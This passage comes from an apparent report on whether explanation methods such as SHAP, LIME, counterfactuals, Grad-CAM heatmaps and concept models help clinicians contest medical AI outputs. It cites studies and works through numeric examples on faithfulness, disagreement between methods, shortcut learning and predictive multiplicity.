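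She also needs to know whom the software compares the patient with. For a model that simply adds up weighted inputs, and if the inputs are independent, Lundberg and Lee show that the share of input *i* is its weight times its distance from the average:

$$\phi_i = b_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Suppose fast breathing adds 1 to the total in a logistic regression. On a ward where 20% of patients breathe fast, the share assigned to fast breathing is 0.8 for a patient who has it. On a ward where 60% do, the share is 0.4, although neither the patient nor the model has changed.

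Exact calculation is rarely practical for complex models. A model with 31 inputs has more than two billion sets *S*, so the software usually samples them. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients, often as though the inputs were unrelated. It may then combine one patient's oxygen level with another's breathing rate and test the model on a combination that no patient could have. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that SHAP can give incorrect explanations when inputs are strongly related, as vital signs are.

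### LIME, counterfactuals and anchors

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, describes how the prediction changes close to one patient. The software makes many slightly altered copies of his data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula *g* to the results:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *L* measures how far *g* is from the model *f*, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the patient, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The nurse sees the slopes of *g* and can object if one has the wrong sign, for instance if a higher lactate appears to lower the risk.

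Lundberg and Lee note that LIME relies on rules of thumb for these settings, so a different definition of "close" may produce different slopes. The weights can also change with the model's training data. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, age had a LIME weight of 0.15 for one lung cancer patient when the researchers trained the model on balanced data, and 0.01 when they used the original, unbalanced data. These were two different models, so both weights may be correct.

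A counterfactual explanation is a set of inputs $x_c$ as close as possible to the patient's own that would have led to a different decision:

$$x_c = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{d}(x') \neq \hat{d}(x)$$

This shows the nurse how large an error in the record would have to be to matter. Ordinary variation between two lactate tests would not explain a gap of 1.9, but a typing error could. But an alert usually has many counterfactuals. A younger man with the same lactate might not trigger an alert either, and which of the two the software shows depends on how it weighs a year of age against a unit of lactate. Freiesleben and colleagues add that most programs return a close counterfactual, but not necessarily the closest.

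An anchor is a set of conditions *B* that almost settles the decision. Its precision is the share of nearby cases *z* meeting those conditions that get the same decision as the patient:

$$\text{prec}(B) = P\big(\hat{d}(z) = \hat{d}(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } B\big)$$

The nurse sees a rule and can object that it is not a good enough reason, for instance because some drugs also raise lactate.

In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed 11 Dutch clinicians SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a small set of readable rules. Most preferred the scores because they could understand them at a glance, although one asked "is it really then that simple?" The counterfactual took longer to understand. One clinician objected that it described a different patient, and saw no reason to look at that patient rather than any of the endless others.

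### What a clash with intuition proves

Freiesleben and colleagues prove three theorems about what follows when an explanation conflicts with something the nurse knows about medicine. They make the generous assumption that she is right.

A counterfactual explanation can show that the software treats two nearly identical patients differently. A reader who knows that both should get the same decision can conclude that one of the decisions is wrong. In a lending example, a model rejected someone who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Either the rejection or the acceptance could be the mistake.

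Suppose LIME gives an input a negative slope, but a higher value of that input can never lower the actual risk. If the LIME formula fits the model well, the model must give a wrong probability for some inputs close to the patient's. The fit is good enough for this conclusion if the formula's average squared error is smaller than the variance that the disputed input contributes to the formula's output. With a worse fit, the negative slope may come from an error in the LIME formula rather than in the model.

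A person may know that conditions *A* are enough to justify one decision, while the model nearly always makes the opposite decision when the anchor *B* holds. If nearby cases that satisfy both *A* and *B* are more common than the exceptions to the anchor, the model must decide at least one of them wrongly.

None of this proves an error about the patient herself. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a model that has a single input *x* between 0 and 1. The true risk equals *x*, so the correct decision is to flag anyone at 0.5 or above. The model's estimate rises too steeply and then falls again:

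$$\hat{p}(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5 \\ 2-2x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It therefore flags people between 0.25 and 0.75. This is a bad model, but it is right about all three of the people in their counterexamples:

| Explanation | The person's *x* | What the explanation reveals | An error nearby | Decision about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | A slightly higher *x* would change the decision | The model flags someone at 0.26 | Not flagged, correctly |
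| LIME | 0.60 | A higher *x* lowers the estimate | The estimate at 0.55 is 90%, not 55% | Flagged, correctly |
| Anchor | 0.55 | The model flags everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 | The model flags someone at 0.49 | Flagged, correctly |

The anchor example depends on the rule not covering the person. Under the rule, an *x* below 0.5 is enough reason not to flag someone, and this person's *x* is 0.55. If a correct rule did cover the patient and the model's decision contradicted it, the decision would be wrong, but the nurse could show that with the rule and the patient's data, without the anchor.

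The theorems do not cover SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other explanation methods, but have not proved it. In practice, the nurse is often in a weaker position than the theorems assume, because intuitions can be wrong. For example, both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous, so someone who expects risk to rise steadily with temperature will mistakenly think a sound model is faulty.

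### Contesting a case and contesting a model

An explanation can be useful without being proof. A nurse who sees that lactate raised the score most will check the lactate first. If she finds a typing error, she has evidence that can overturn the alert, without having to check everything else.

Brankovic and colleagues tested explanations of models that predicted whether a patient in an Australian hospital would trigger an alarm in the next eight hours. For correct predictions, they compared the top factor in the explanation with the vital sign that later set off the alarm. The two matched in 48% of cases when SHAP explained a model made of decision trees and in 69% when it explained a neural network. They matched in 73% with another method, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers. When the researchers left out cases where the top factor was administrative, such as the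 length of the hospital stay, all the figures rose to between 75% and 80%.

These figures suggest that the top factor is a reasonable guide to what to examine. The comparison included only correct predictions, so it is unknown whether the top factor also helps a nurse find the fault behind a false alarm. The figures also do not measure faithfulness, because a model may have relied on a patient's oxygen level even though blood pressure set off the alarm.

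An explanation can also expose a fault that affects many patients. The overseer can then complain to the committee that chose the model without having to prove that any particular output was wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known example, which began in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset, a network gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression.

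One system that learned readable rules from the data treated asthma as protective, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Software that used this pattern to decide admissions would have sent those patients home.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to remove it. They still rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

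Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalized additive model. It replaces each weight of a logistic regression with a curve, and their version adds a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A doctor can look up a patient's value on each curve and see how much it adds to the total. A scorecard such as the National Early Warning Score works similarly but replaces each curve with a few fixed steps. On data from 14,199 patients, the new model ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression. The 1990s network had outperformed logistic regression by about two points on the same data, so the readable model was roughly as good as the network.

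The asthma pattern was still there, and the researchers could delete or redraw its curve. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, probably for similar reasons, and nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Another curve revealed that the recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal.

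Caruana (2022), like the ethicist Alex John London, sees the asthma pattern as a fault only for some uses. A health insurer can use the original model, but a doctor choosing treatment needs a repaired one.

Correcting the effect of asthma in the model takes judgment. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such models, sets the effect to zero. It calls this edit conservative because the true risk for patients with asthma may be above average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding an input for the extra care these patients received and retraining the model, which would probably reverse the effect. But nearly all of them got that care, so their data can hardly show how large the effect should be.

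A successful challenge to the model can also decide an individual patient's case. If a woman with asthma gets a low score, the model used the faulty asthma term to calculate it. Staff can remove the term and run the model again. If her score then crosses the threshold for admission, she has a strong reason to contest the original advice.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies, of whom 21 had seen explanation methods conflict over the same prediction. They usually meant that the methods chose different top factors, ranked them differently, or disagreed on whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues measure the first kind of conflict by the overlap between the top *k* factors of two explanations:

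$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

If SHAP lists lactate, age and pulse, and LIME lists lactate, temperature and breathing rate, their agreement is one third because they share only lactate. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers about how to resolve such conflicts amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or "I don't know".

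How much explanation methods disagree on medical data varies widely. SHAP and LIME gave the same top three factors in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*. They shared one to four of their top five factors in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest correlation between any two methods' rankings was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

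Brankovic and colleagues found that the explanation methods they compared agreed on the top factor in 84% of deterioration cases, on the top two in 20%, and on the top three in less than 3%. For children's readmission to hospital, the methods agreed on the top factor in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%. Part of this disagreement comes from comparing explanations of different models as well as different methods. Related vital signs can also stand in for one another, so two different lists of top factors may point to the same medical problem. The 84% figure is hard to reconcile with another of their results, that an administrative factor ranked first in 37% of cases for one combination of model and method and in 2.7% for another. The figures may cover different sets of cases.

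Explanation methods can conflict without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a model's predicted risk jumps when lactate passes 4 and stays flat above that. For a patient with a lactate of 6, SHAP gives lactate a large share because the patient is far above the average. LIME may give it a weight of zero because small changes around 6 make no difference. Brankovic and colleagues infer from such conflicts that at least some of the explanations must be incorrect, but in this example both are right. Agreement also proves little, since two methods can agree about a model that has learned something false.

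*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports how seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care reacted to conflicting explanations. Interviewers showed them a prototype that predicted deterioration in two patients and listed the top three factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but none of the second method's did. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

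The clinicians were mostly untroubled as long as the prediction was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and one doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Another preferred the explanation that "fits with my ground truth". Choosing this way is risky because it favours the explanation a doctor already believes, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

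The study included only correct predictions, so it cannot show what clinicians do when an alert is false and its explanations conflict, which is when they most need to contest the alert. A nurse in that position can check every reading on both lists, at most six if each list has three factors, without deciding which explanation method is better.

### Should hospitals insist on readable models?

Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, and she considers the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would itself be a readable model that could replace it, and one that doesn't match will sometimes mislead. One readable option is a generalized additive model, which calculates the score from the same curves that appear on the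 screen.

Caruana and colleagues' results support her view of the trade-off. Besides the pneumonia model, they built one that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 78.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best black-box model they tried.

Other studies found that some less readable models predict better than readable ones. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) reports that readable models of children's asthma attacks in coastal Virginia performed worse than neural networks. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) compared three models that predict heart attacks, using artificial records of 10,000 people. Logistic regression ranked pairs correctly 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a neural network and 96% for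 a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Of the people whom logistic regression flagged, 46% had a heart attack, compared with 83% for the random forest. The gap might be smaller on real patients, but one this large would mean many needless alarms.

In their report on an expert group that the British medicines regulator set up, Alattal and colleagues recommend a readable model when it performs about as well as a black box. This rule is sensible but leaves open how much accuracy a hospital should give up to be able to find and fix faults like the asthma pattern. The answer probably depends on whether staff have other ways to catch them.

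Readable models can also give false confidence. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were worse at noticing a model's mistakes when the model was supposedly easy to interpret. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations, not causes, and that a curve can change when developers add or remove another input. Their pneumonia model shows a jump in risk at about age 67, which might reflect retirement, a change of insurance, or chance.

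A model's size can also make its scores hard to explain. Two of the clinicians Röber and colleagues interviewed thought a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and they explain individual predictions by showing the six that raised the patient's risk most. For one patient with a 93% risk, all six were drugs, mostly for cancer or its side effects. These six account for only about a third of the difference between that patient's score and an average one, so a doctor who disputed all of them might still not have found what drove the prediction.

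## Explaining a reading of a medical image

A nurse who learns that lactate raised a score can look up the lactate. The inputs to image software are pixels, 102,400 of them in a 320 by 320 chest X-ray, and no single pixel means anything to a radiologist. Developers therefore often add a saliency map, a heatmap over the image that marks the areas that most influenced the output. LIME and SHAP can produce such maps, but many developers use Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced.

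### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

A convolutional neural network, until recently the usual kind for images, passes a picture through layers of pattern detectors called channels. In the last of these layers, each channel produces a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern is present in each part of the image. One network tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) has 1,024 channels, each with a 10-by-10 grid.

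Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the value of channel *k* in one cell, and let $z_c$ be the network's score for a finding such as pneumonia. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score would rise if channel *k* rose slightly, averaged over all *H* × *W* cells. It uses these averages as weights, adds up the weighted channels in each cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

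The software then stretches the grid *L* over the X-ray and colours it.

Suppose a network has only two channels. One responds to cloudy patches and has a weight of 2, and the other responds to sharp rib edges and has a weight of −1. A cell of the map with values of 3 and 1 gets a total of 5 and turns red. A cell with values of 0 and 4 gets −4, which becomes zero, so the radiologist never sees this evidence against pneumonia. She also cannot tell that cloudiness made the first cell red, because the map shows where the network was sensitive but not which features it responded to there.

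Chapagai and colleagues also point out that the heatmap can't be used as an independent check on whether the score is right. Their convolutional network computes its score by averaging each channel over the grid and adding up the weighted averages. In any network built this way, the map's values, before negative ones are set to zero, add up to a fixed multiple of the score minus a constant, so the heatmap only rearranges the evidence behind the score.

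### Does the map depend on the model?

*Grad-CAM* reported that its heatmaps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Grad-CAM's maps changed in both tests. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same when the weights were random and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning anything.

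*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test in which each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. So a failure may reflect the test images more than the method, and a pass shows only that the map depends on the model. Chapagai and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps passed the random-weight test in 2026 but did badly in the tests that matter more to a radiologist.

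### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' marks

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the human benchmark, and its rate of placing the hottest point inside the outline was 29.4% worse.

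The gap was widest for lung lesions and generally larger for small or complicated shapes. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes, very accurately, but the hottest point on the saliency map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues caution that poor maps could come from either the network or the saliency method.

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison on 520 findings from the same collection. The hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The figure for radiologists was 88.8%. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result than either network achieved here, 91% on 912 CT images, perhaps because a tumour on a CT slice is a clearer target than a faint shadow on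 an X-ray.

### Can a heatmap expose a wrong finding?

An overseer needs the heatmap to look different when the output is wrong. Many evaluations cannot show whether it does. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians judged that 95 of 100 heatmaps at least partly matched the expected abnormality, but all 100 came from images that the software classified correctly.

Chapagai and colleagues examined wrong flags as well as correct ones. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, and between 47% and 66% of the flagged findings were false, depending on the site and the network. For each flag, the researchers divided the share of the heat map's heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so evenly spread heat scores 1. The convolutional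 network's median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps lowered this to 50.3%, but keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered it to 42.1%. On the NIH images, choosing by heatmap slightly raised the share of false flags. A rule tuned on the NIH images to combine confidence with the heatmap score did worse in Hanoi than confidence alone.

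A likely reason is that a confident false alarm is usually triggered by something in the chest that resembles disease. The test's score measures only whether the heat is on the chest. A radiologist would also check whether it is on the right part of the lung and whether anything is visible there, but no radiologists read the maps in this study. Still, the results show that heat over the lungs is no reason to believe a finding.

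A heatmap beside each flagged finding also doesn't help with findings that the software misses. With thresholds set on NIH images, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford.

### Models that recognise the hospital

A heatmap can even highlight the lungs because of something other than the patient's anatomy. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, and from NIH, where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone put an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it 86.1% of the time. A network trained on both collections did so 93.1% of the time on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 81.5% of the time on those from Indiana.

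To find out whether the unequal pneumonia rates were to blame, the researchers built training sets that differed only in those rates:

| Pneumonia rate in training | Pairs ranked correctly, same two sources | Pairs ranked correctly, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 89.9% | 64.1% |

The unequal rates made the network look better in tests at the original hospitals but perform worse elsewhere, as expected if it had learned to recognise the hospital.

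Another network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the view. But in a sample of NIH images, most of the 49 regions the researchers examined were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A radiologist would notice a problem if a heat map highlighted the token, but a highlighted lung might look reasonable even if the network was responding to the hospital's image processing.

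Heatmaps can still help people find faults in a model. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. The heatmaps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of an X-ray, which differed in style between the positive and negative images. Swapping these markers between images changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks were using the markers.

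Recent work also finds traces of the hospital and scanner in foundation models, which developers train on large collections and then adapt to many tasks. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, using such models' internal summaries of chest X-rays, identified with 85.7% accuracy which of 15 manufacturers had made the scanner. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology models on tissue from 34 centres, in which several grouped images more by centre than by biology.

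The same review warns that a model can contain such a trace without relying on it. Removing the trace may also discard useful information, because the choice of scanner can reflect how ill the patient is. But some models do seem to rely on it. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) cites a study of ten pathology models whose errors followed features shared by images from the same centre.

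### Similar cases and altered images

A pathologist can dispute an explanation more easily when it shows other patients' slides than when it marks part of the image in red. Some software searches a collection for the cases most similar to the patient's and shows them with their diagnoses. Other software shows prototypes, which are representative examples of a category. The pathologist can object that the examples show inflammation and her patient's slide does not, or that the examples have different diagnoses from one another.

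Innani and colleagues match these methods to different reasons for doubting an output. If the nearest cases have conflicting diagnoses, the model probably hasn't learned a consistent pattern for cases of this kind. If no similar case exists, the pathologist can tell from a trust score, which measures the distance to the nearest labelled examples. If a tiny change to the image would reverse the output, she can see that change in a counterfactual image.

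All the searches depend on how the model measures similarity. If the model groups slides by hospital, the "similar" cases may share a scanner rather than a disease, so the pathologist should also see where each case came from.

DeGrave and colleagues made counterfactual images by training networks to redraw COVID-negative X-rays as positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but side markers also appeared or vanished and the image borders changed. The altered images reliably reversed the original networks' outputs. A radiologist who sees both versions can object that a marker is not a sign of COVID-19. But several features change at once, so someone still has to test them separately, as the researchers did by swapping markers.

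Realistic alterations are hard to make, especially for tissue. To test whether one area matters, Innani and colleagues recommend blurring it or filling it in with neighbouring tissue instead of blanking it out.

### Correcting a finding

A concept model predicts findings that clinicians have names for, then calculates the diagnosis from them. In breast ultrasound, these can be the standard BI-RADS descriptors, such as the shape of a lump's margin. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding can change it, and the software recalculates the diagnosis.

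Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, give the formula for a simple version in which the last step adds up weighted findings. If the software gives finding *j* a probability $q_j$ and a weight $w_j$, and the correct value is $c_j$ (1 for present, 0 for absent), the correction changes the total by

$$\Delta z = (c_j - q_j)\,w_j$$

In an invented example, the total starts at −5, and the software recommends a biopsy if the probability of cancer exceeds 2%:

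| Finding | Probability | Weight | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular margin | 0.9 | 4 | 3.60 |
| Taller than wide | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Shadow behind the lump | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

The total is −0.75, which gives a probability of 32%, so the software recommends a biopsy. The radiologist sees that the margin is smooth and sets the first finding to 0. This changes the total by (0 − 0.9) × 4 = −3.6, to −4.35. The probability falls to 1.3%, and the software no longer recommends a biopsy. A heatmap would not let her change the output by correcting a clinical finding.

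How much corrections help depends on the task. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced every wrong finding with the true one. This raised the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly by 1.1 percentage points for masses, 3.4 for calcifications and 13.9 for lung nodules. Gains in practice would probably be smaller, because a radiologist has to notice the wrong findings herself and may be mistaken about some. Even the two experienced readers who labelled ultrasound images for Lai and colleagues disagreed on some, and a senior reader settled those cases.

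### When a true correction makes the output worse

Suppose the lump in the example is cancer after all. Its margin is smooth, as the radiologist said, but the lump is also taller than wide, which the software missed. The two errors had partly cancelled out, so when she corrected only one of them, the software stopped recommending a biopsy that the patient needed. If she also sets "taller than wide" to 1, the total rises by 1.8 to −2.55 and the probability rises to 7%, so the software recommends the biopsy again. She should therefore check the other findings before she relies on the new output.

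In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with photographs of birds. Their models used 50 findings, such as the colour of a wing, which the researchers corrected one by one in 512 random orders. For models trained to do well once every finding was correct, 91.2% of the sequences at some point made predictions worse on average than with no corrections. Penalising harmful steps during training lowered this to 51.4%. Both figures include even tiny losses, and the largest loss in a sequence was usually small.

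Correcting a finding can make a prediction worse for reasons other than cancelling errors. Many concept models have a side channel for information that the named findings leave out. A correction changes the finding but not the side channel, and that combination may never have appeared in the training data. Findings can also depend on one another. In *TRACE* (2026), a model that tracks brain tumours, correcting more than two randomly chosen findings gave worse results than correcting none. A corrected tumour measurement could, for example, contradict an uncorrected percentage change.

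A radiologist can also correct a finding on the screen and see the diagnosis hardly change. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that corrections affect a model's predictions less when those predictions depend less on the named findings.

Lai and colleagues warn that an unresponsive model can look safe. They measure a prediction's error as a loss, and separate the harm that corrections do from the good:

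$$\text{loss after correction} = \text{loss before} + \text{harm} - \text{gain}$$

If a model ignores every correction, corrections neither harm nor improve its predictions. On three collections of breast ultrasound images, the researchers tested a training method that focuses on the worst result a correction could produce. In all 21 comparisons, the method reduced the harm from corrections but reduced the gain by more, so the corrected predictions were worse than those of a model trained on average results. A hospital choosing a concept model should ask for measures of both the harm and the gain from corrections.

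### An explanation and a reason to act

Even if a heatmap has causal validity, meaning that its red area did influence the prediction, two questions remain, which Innani and colleagues treat separately. Causability concerns whether a specialist can connect that area with something known about the disease, and justifiability concerns whether a hospital can defend using the software and acting on its output.

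Their example is a model that predicts survival from slides of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. An explanation could faithfully show that the prediction rests on a pattern of dead tissue that pathologists already associate with poor survival, or that it rests on the edge of the slide, but only the first can be medically meaningful. Even that explanation is not enough to choose a treatment, because a heatmap "cannot by itself justify clinical deployment or patient-level action".

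That justification has to come from tests on comparable patients and scanners, from accurate probabilities, and from the usual standard of care. In the ultrasound example, the smooth margin explains why the probability fell to 1.3%. Skipping the biopsy is reasonable only if about 1.3% of lumps with that result turn out to be cancer, which neither a heatmap nor a list of findings can show.

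## Evidence that can overturn an output

As an alternative to model explanations, Freiesleben and colleagues propose evidence that an input was wrong, that equally good models disagree, or that the model did not use a relevant fact.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes two standards for evidence against an output. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues hope all three kinds of evidence can meet the overturn standard, but disagreement among models usually meets only the triggering standard.

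### Correcting an input and running the model again

In an invented example, prescreening software gives a 72-year-old man a 12% chance of passing formal screening for a heart failure trial. The coordinator's list includes only patients above 30%. The software used an eGFR of 27 from a blood test 18 months ago, when he was in hospital with a severe infection. Last week another laboratory measured it at 54. His record also lists stage 4 kidney disease, which a doctor entered because of the old result.

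What-if access, as Freiesleben and colleagues define it, lets a person obtain the model's estimates for a limited number of inputs that she chooses. The coordinator tries three changes:

| Inputs | eGFR | Kidney disease | Estimated chance | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 27 | Stage 4 | 12% | No |
| New result only | 54 | Stage 4 | 26% | No |
| New result and corrected diagnosis | 54 | Stage 3 | 58% | Yes |
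| The same, with a lower reading | 46 | Stage 3 | 49% | Yes |

If she had stopped after changing the eGFR, she would have dropped a good objection, because the outdated diagnosis was still lowering the estimate. The last row shows that ordinary variation between blood tests would not bring his estimate back below 30%.

The laboratory report is the evidence against the output, and the what-if query only shows that the report matters. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if someone can establish the patient's true values, and the model decides differently on them, then his features did not warrant the original decision. They make the strong assumption that the model decides correctly when its inputs are right, but a hospital can hardly deny this while using the model to select patients.

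For a plain rule such as "eGFR of at least 30", the coordinator could compare the numbers herself. What-if access is useful when a model combines many inputs and nobody can tell from the record whether a correction is large enough to matter. (If the record had held no eGFR at all, the trial's missing-information policy would have come into play.)

Someone still has to notice the wrong value, and a counterfactual explanation reveals it only if it happens to mention that input. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* recommends asking people to confirm their records. This works for medication, but few patients know their last eGFR, so staff also need to compare the model's inputs with the original test results.

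### When equally good models disagree

Developers choose a type of model and many settings, and some of these choices are arbitrary, such as a neural network's random starting values. Other choices could have produced a model that performs equally well overall but decides differently about a particular patient. This is called predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "Rashomon set" for a random sample of all the models that the same development process could have produced from the same data.

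Suppose a team trains 20 such models, and 13 classify a woman as eligible while 7 do not. The measure of disagreement is the smaller share:

$$\hat\theta = \min\left(\tfrac{13}{20},\ \tfrac{7}{20}\right) = 0.35$$

Only one of the two labels can be the one that her features warrant. If it is "eligible", 7 of the 20 models are wrong, and if it is "not eligible", 13 are. Either way, a model drawn at random from the 20 has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general version, in which the probability *P* runs over the models that the process could have produced:

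$$P\big(\hat d(x) \neq d(x)\big) \geq \min\big\{P(\hat d(x)=1),\ P(\hat d(x)=0)\big\}$$

Suppose the hospital already uses one of the seven models that reject her. It can no longer defend the rejection by citing the model's overall accuracy, because 13 equally accurate models accept her. The split does not show which group is right, and it does not give her a 65% chance of being eligible, because the 13 may share a mistake. Accepting her would be just as hard to defend on overall accuracy, so the sensible response is for a person to read her chart.

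A small set of models also tends to understate disagreement. If the process would produce equal numbers of models on each side, the true bound is 0.50, but samples of 20 models give 0.41 on average. The proof also assumes correct inputs. Twenty models given the 72-year-old man's outdated eGFR might all reject him.

Models may disagree about which side of the threshold a patient falls on. If their estimates are all close to the threshold, say between 27% and 34%, the patient is a borderline case on the recorded facts. If the estimates are far apart, say between 5% and 80%, the training data probably included too few similar patients, and the overseer has more reason to ignore the estimate altogether.

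### How often models disagree

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each combination of medical image collection and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound, which had only 546 training images.

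On the researchers' main test, nearly all the networks in each group were statistically indistinguishable in overall accuracy, but that test is lenient. A second test, based on whether two networks make mistakes on the same images, distinguished 88% of the abdominal CT networks of one design from the best of them. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from networks that are worse.

A patient's estimated risk can also depend on which model developers choose. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used five techniques to estimate the chance of a blood clot in the leg from the same six facts about 6,087 patients. Three of the models each ranked pairs of patients correctly 84% of the time. For one patient, they gave risks of 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%, so one was above the 2% threshold and two were below it.

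The model that gave 2.8% put every patient in the study above 2%, so its recommendation for further tests gives no information about this patient. This is therefore less clearly a case of predictive multiplicity than it looks. A team should check that models perform comparably at the threshold it uses before it weighs their recommendations against each other.

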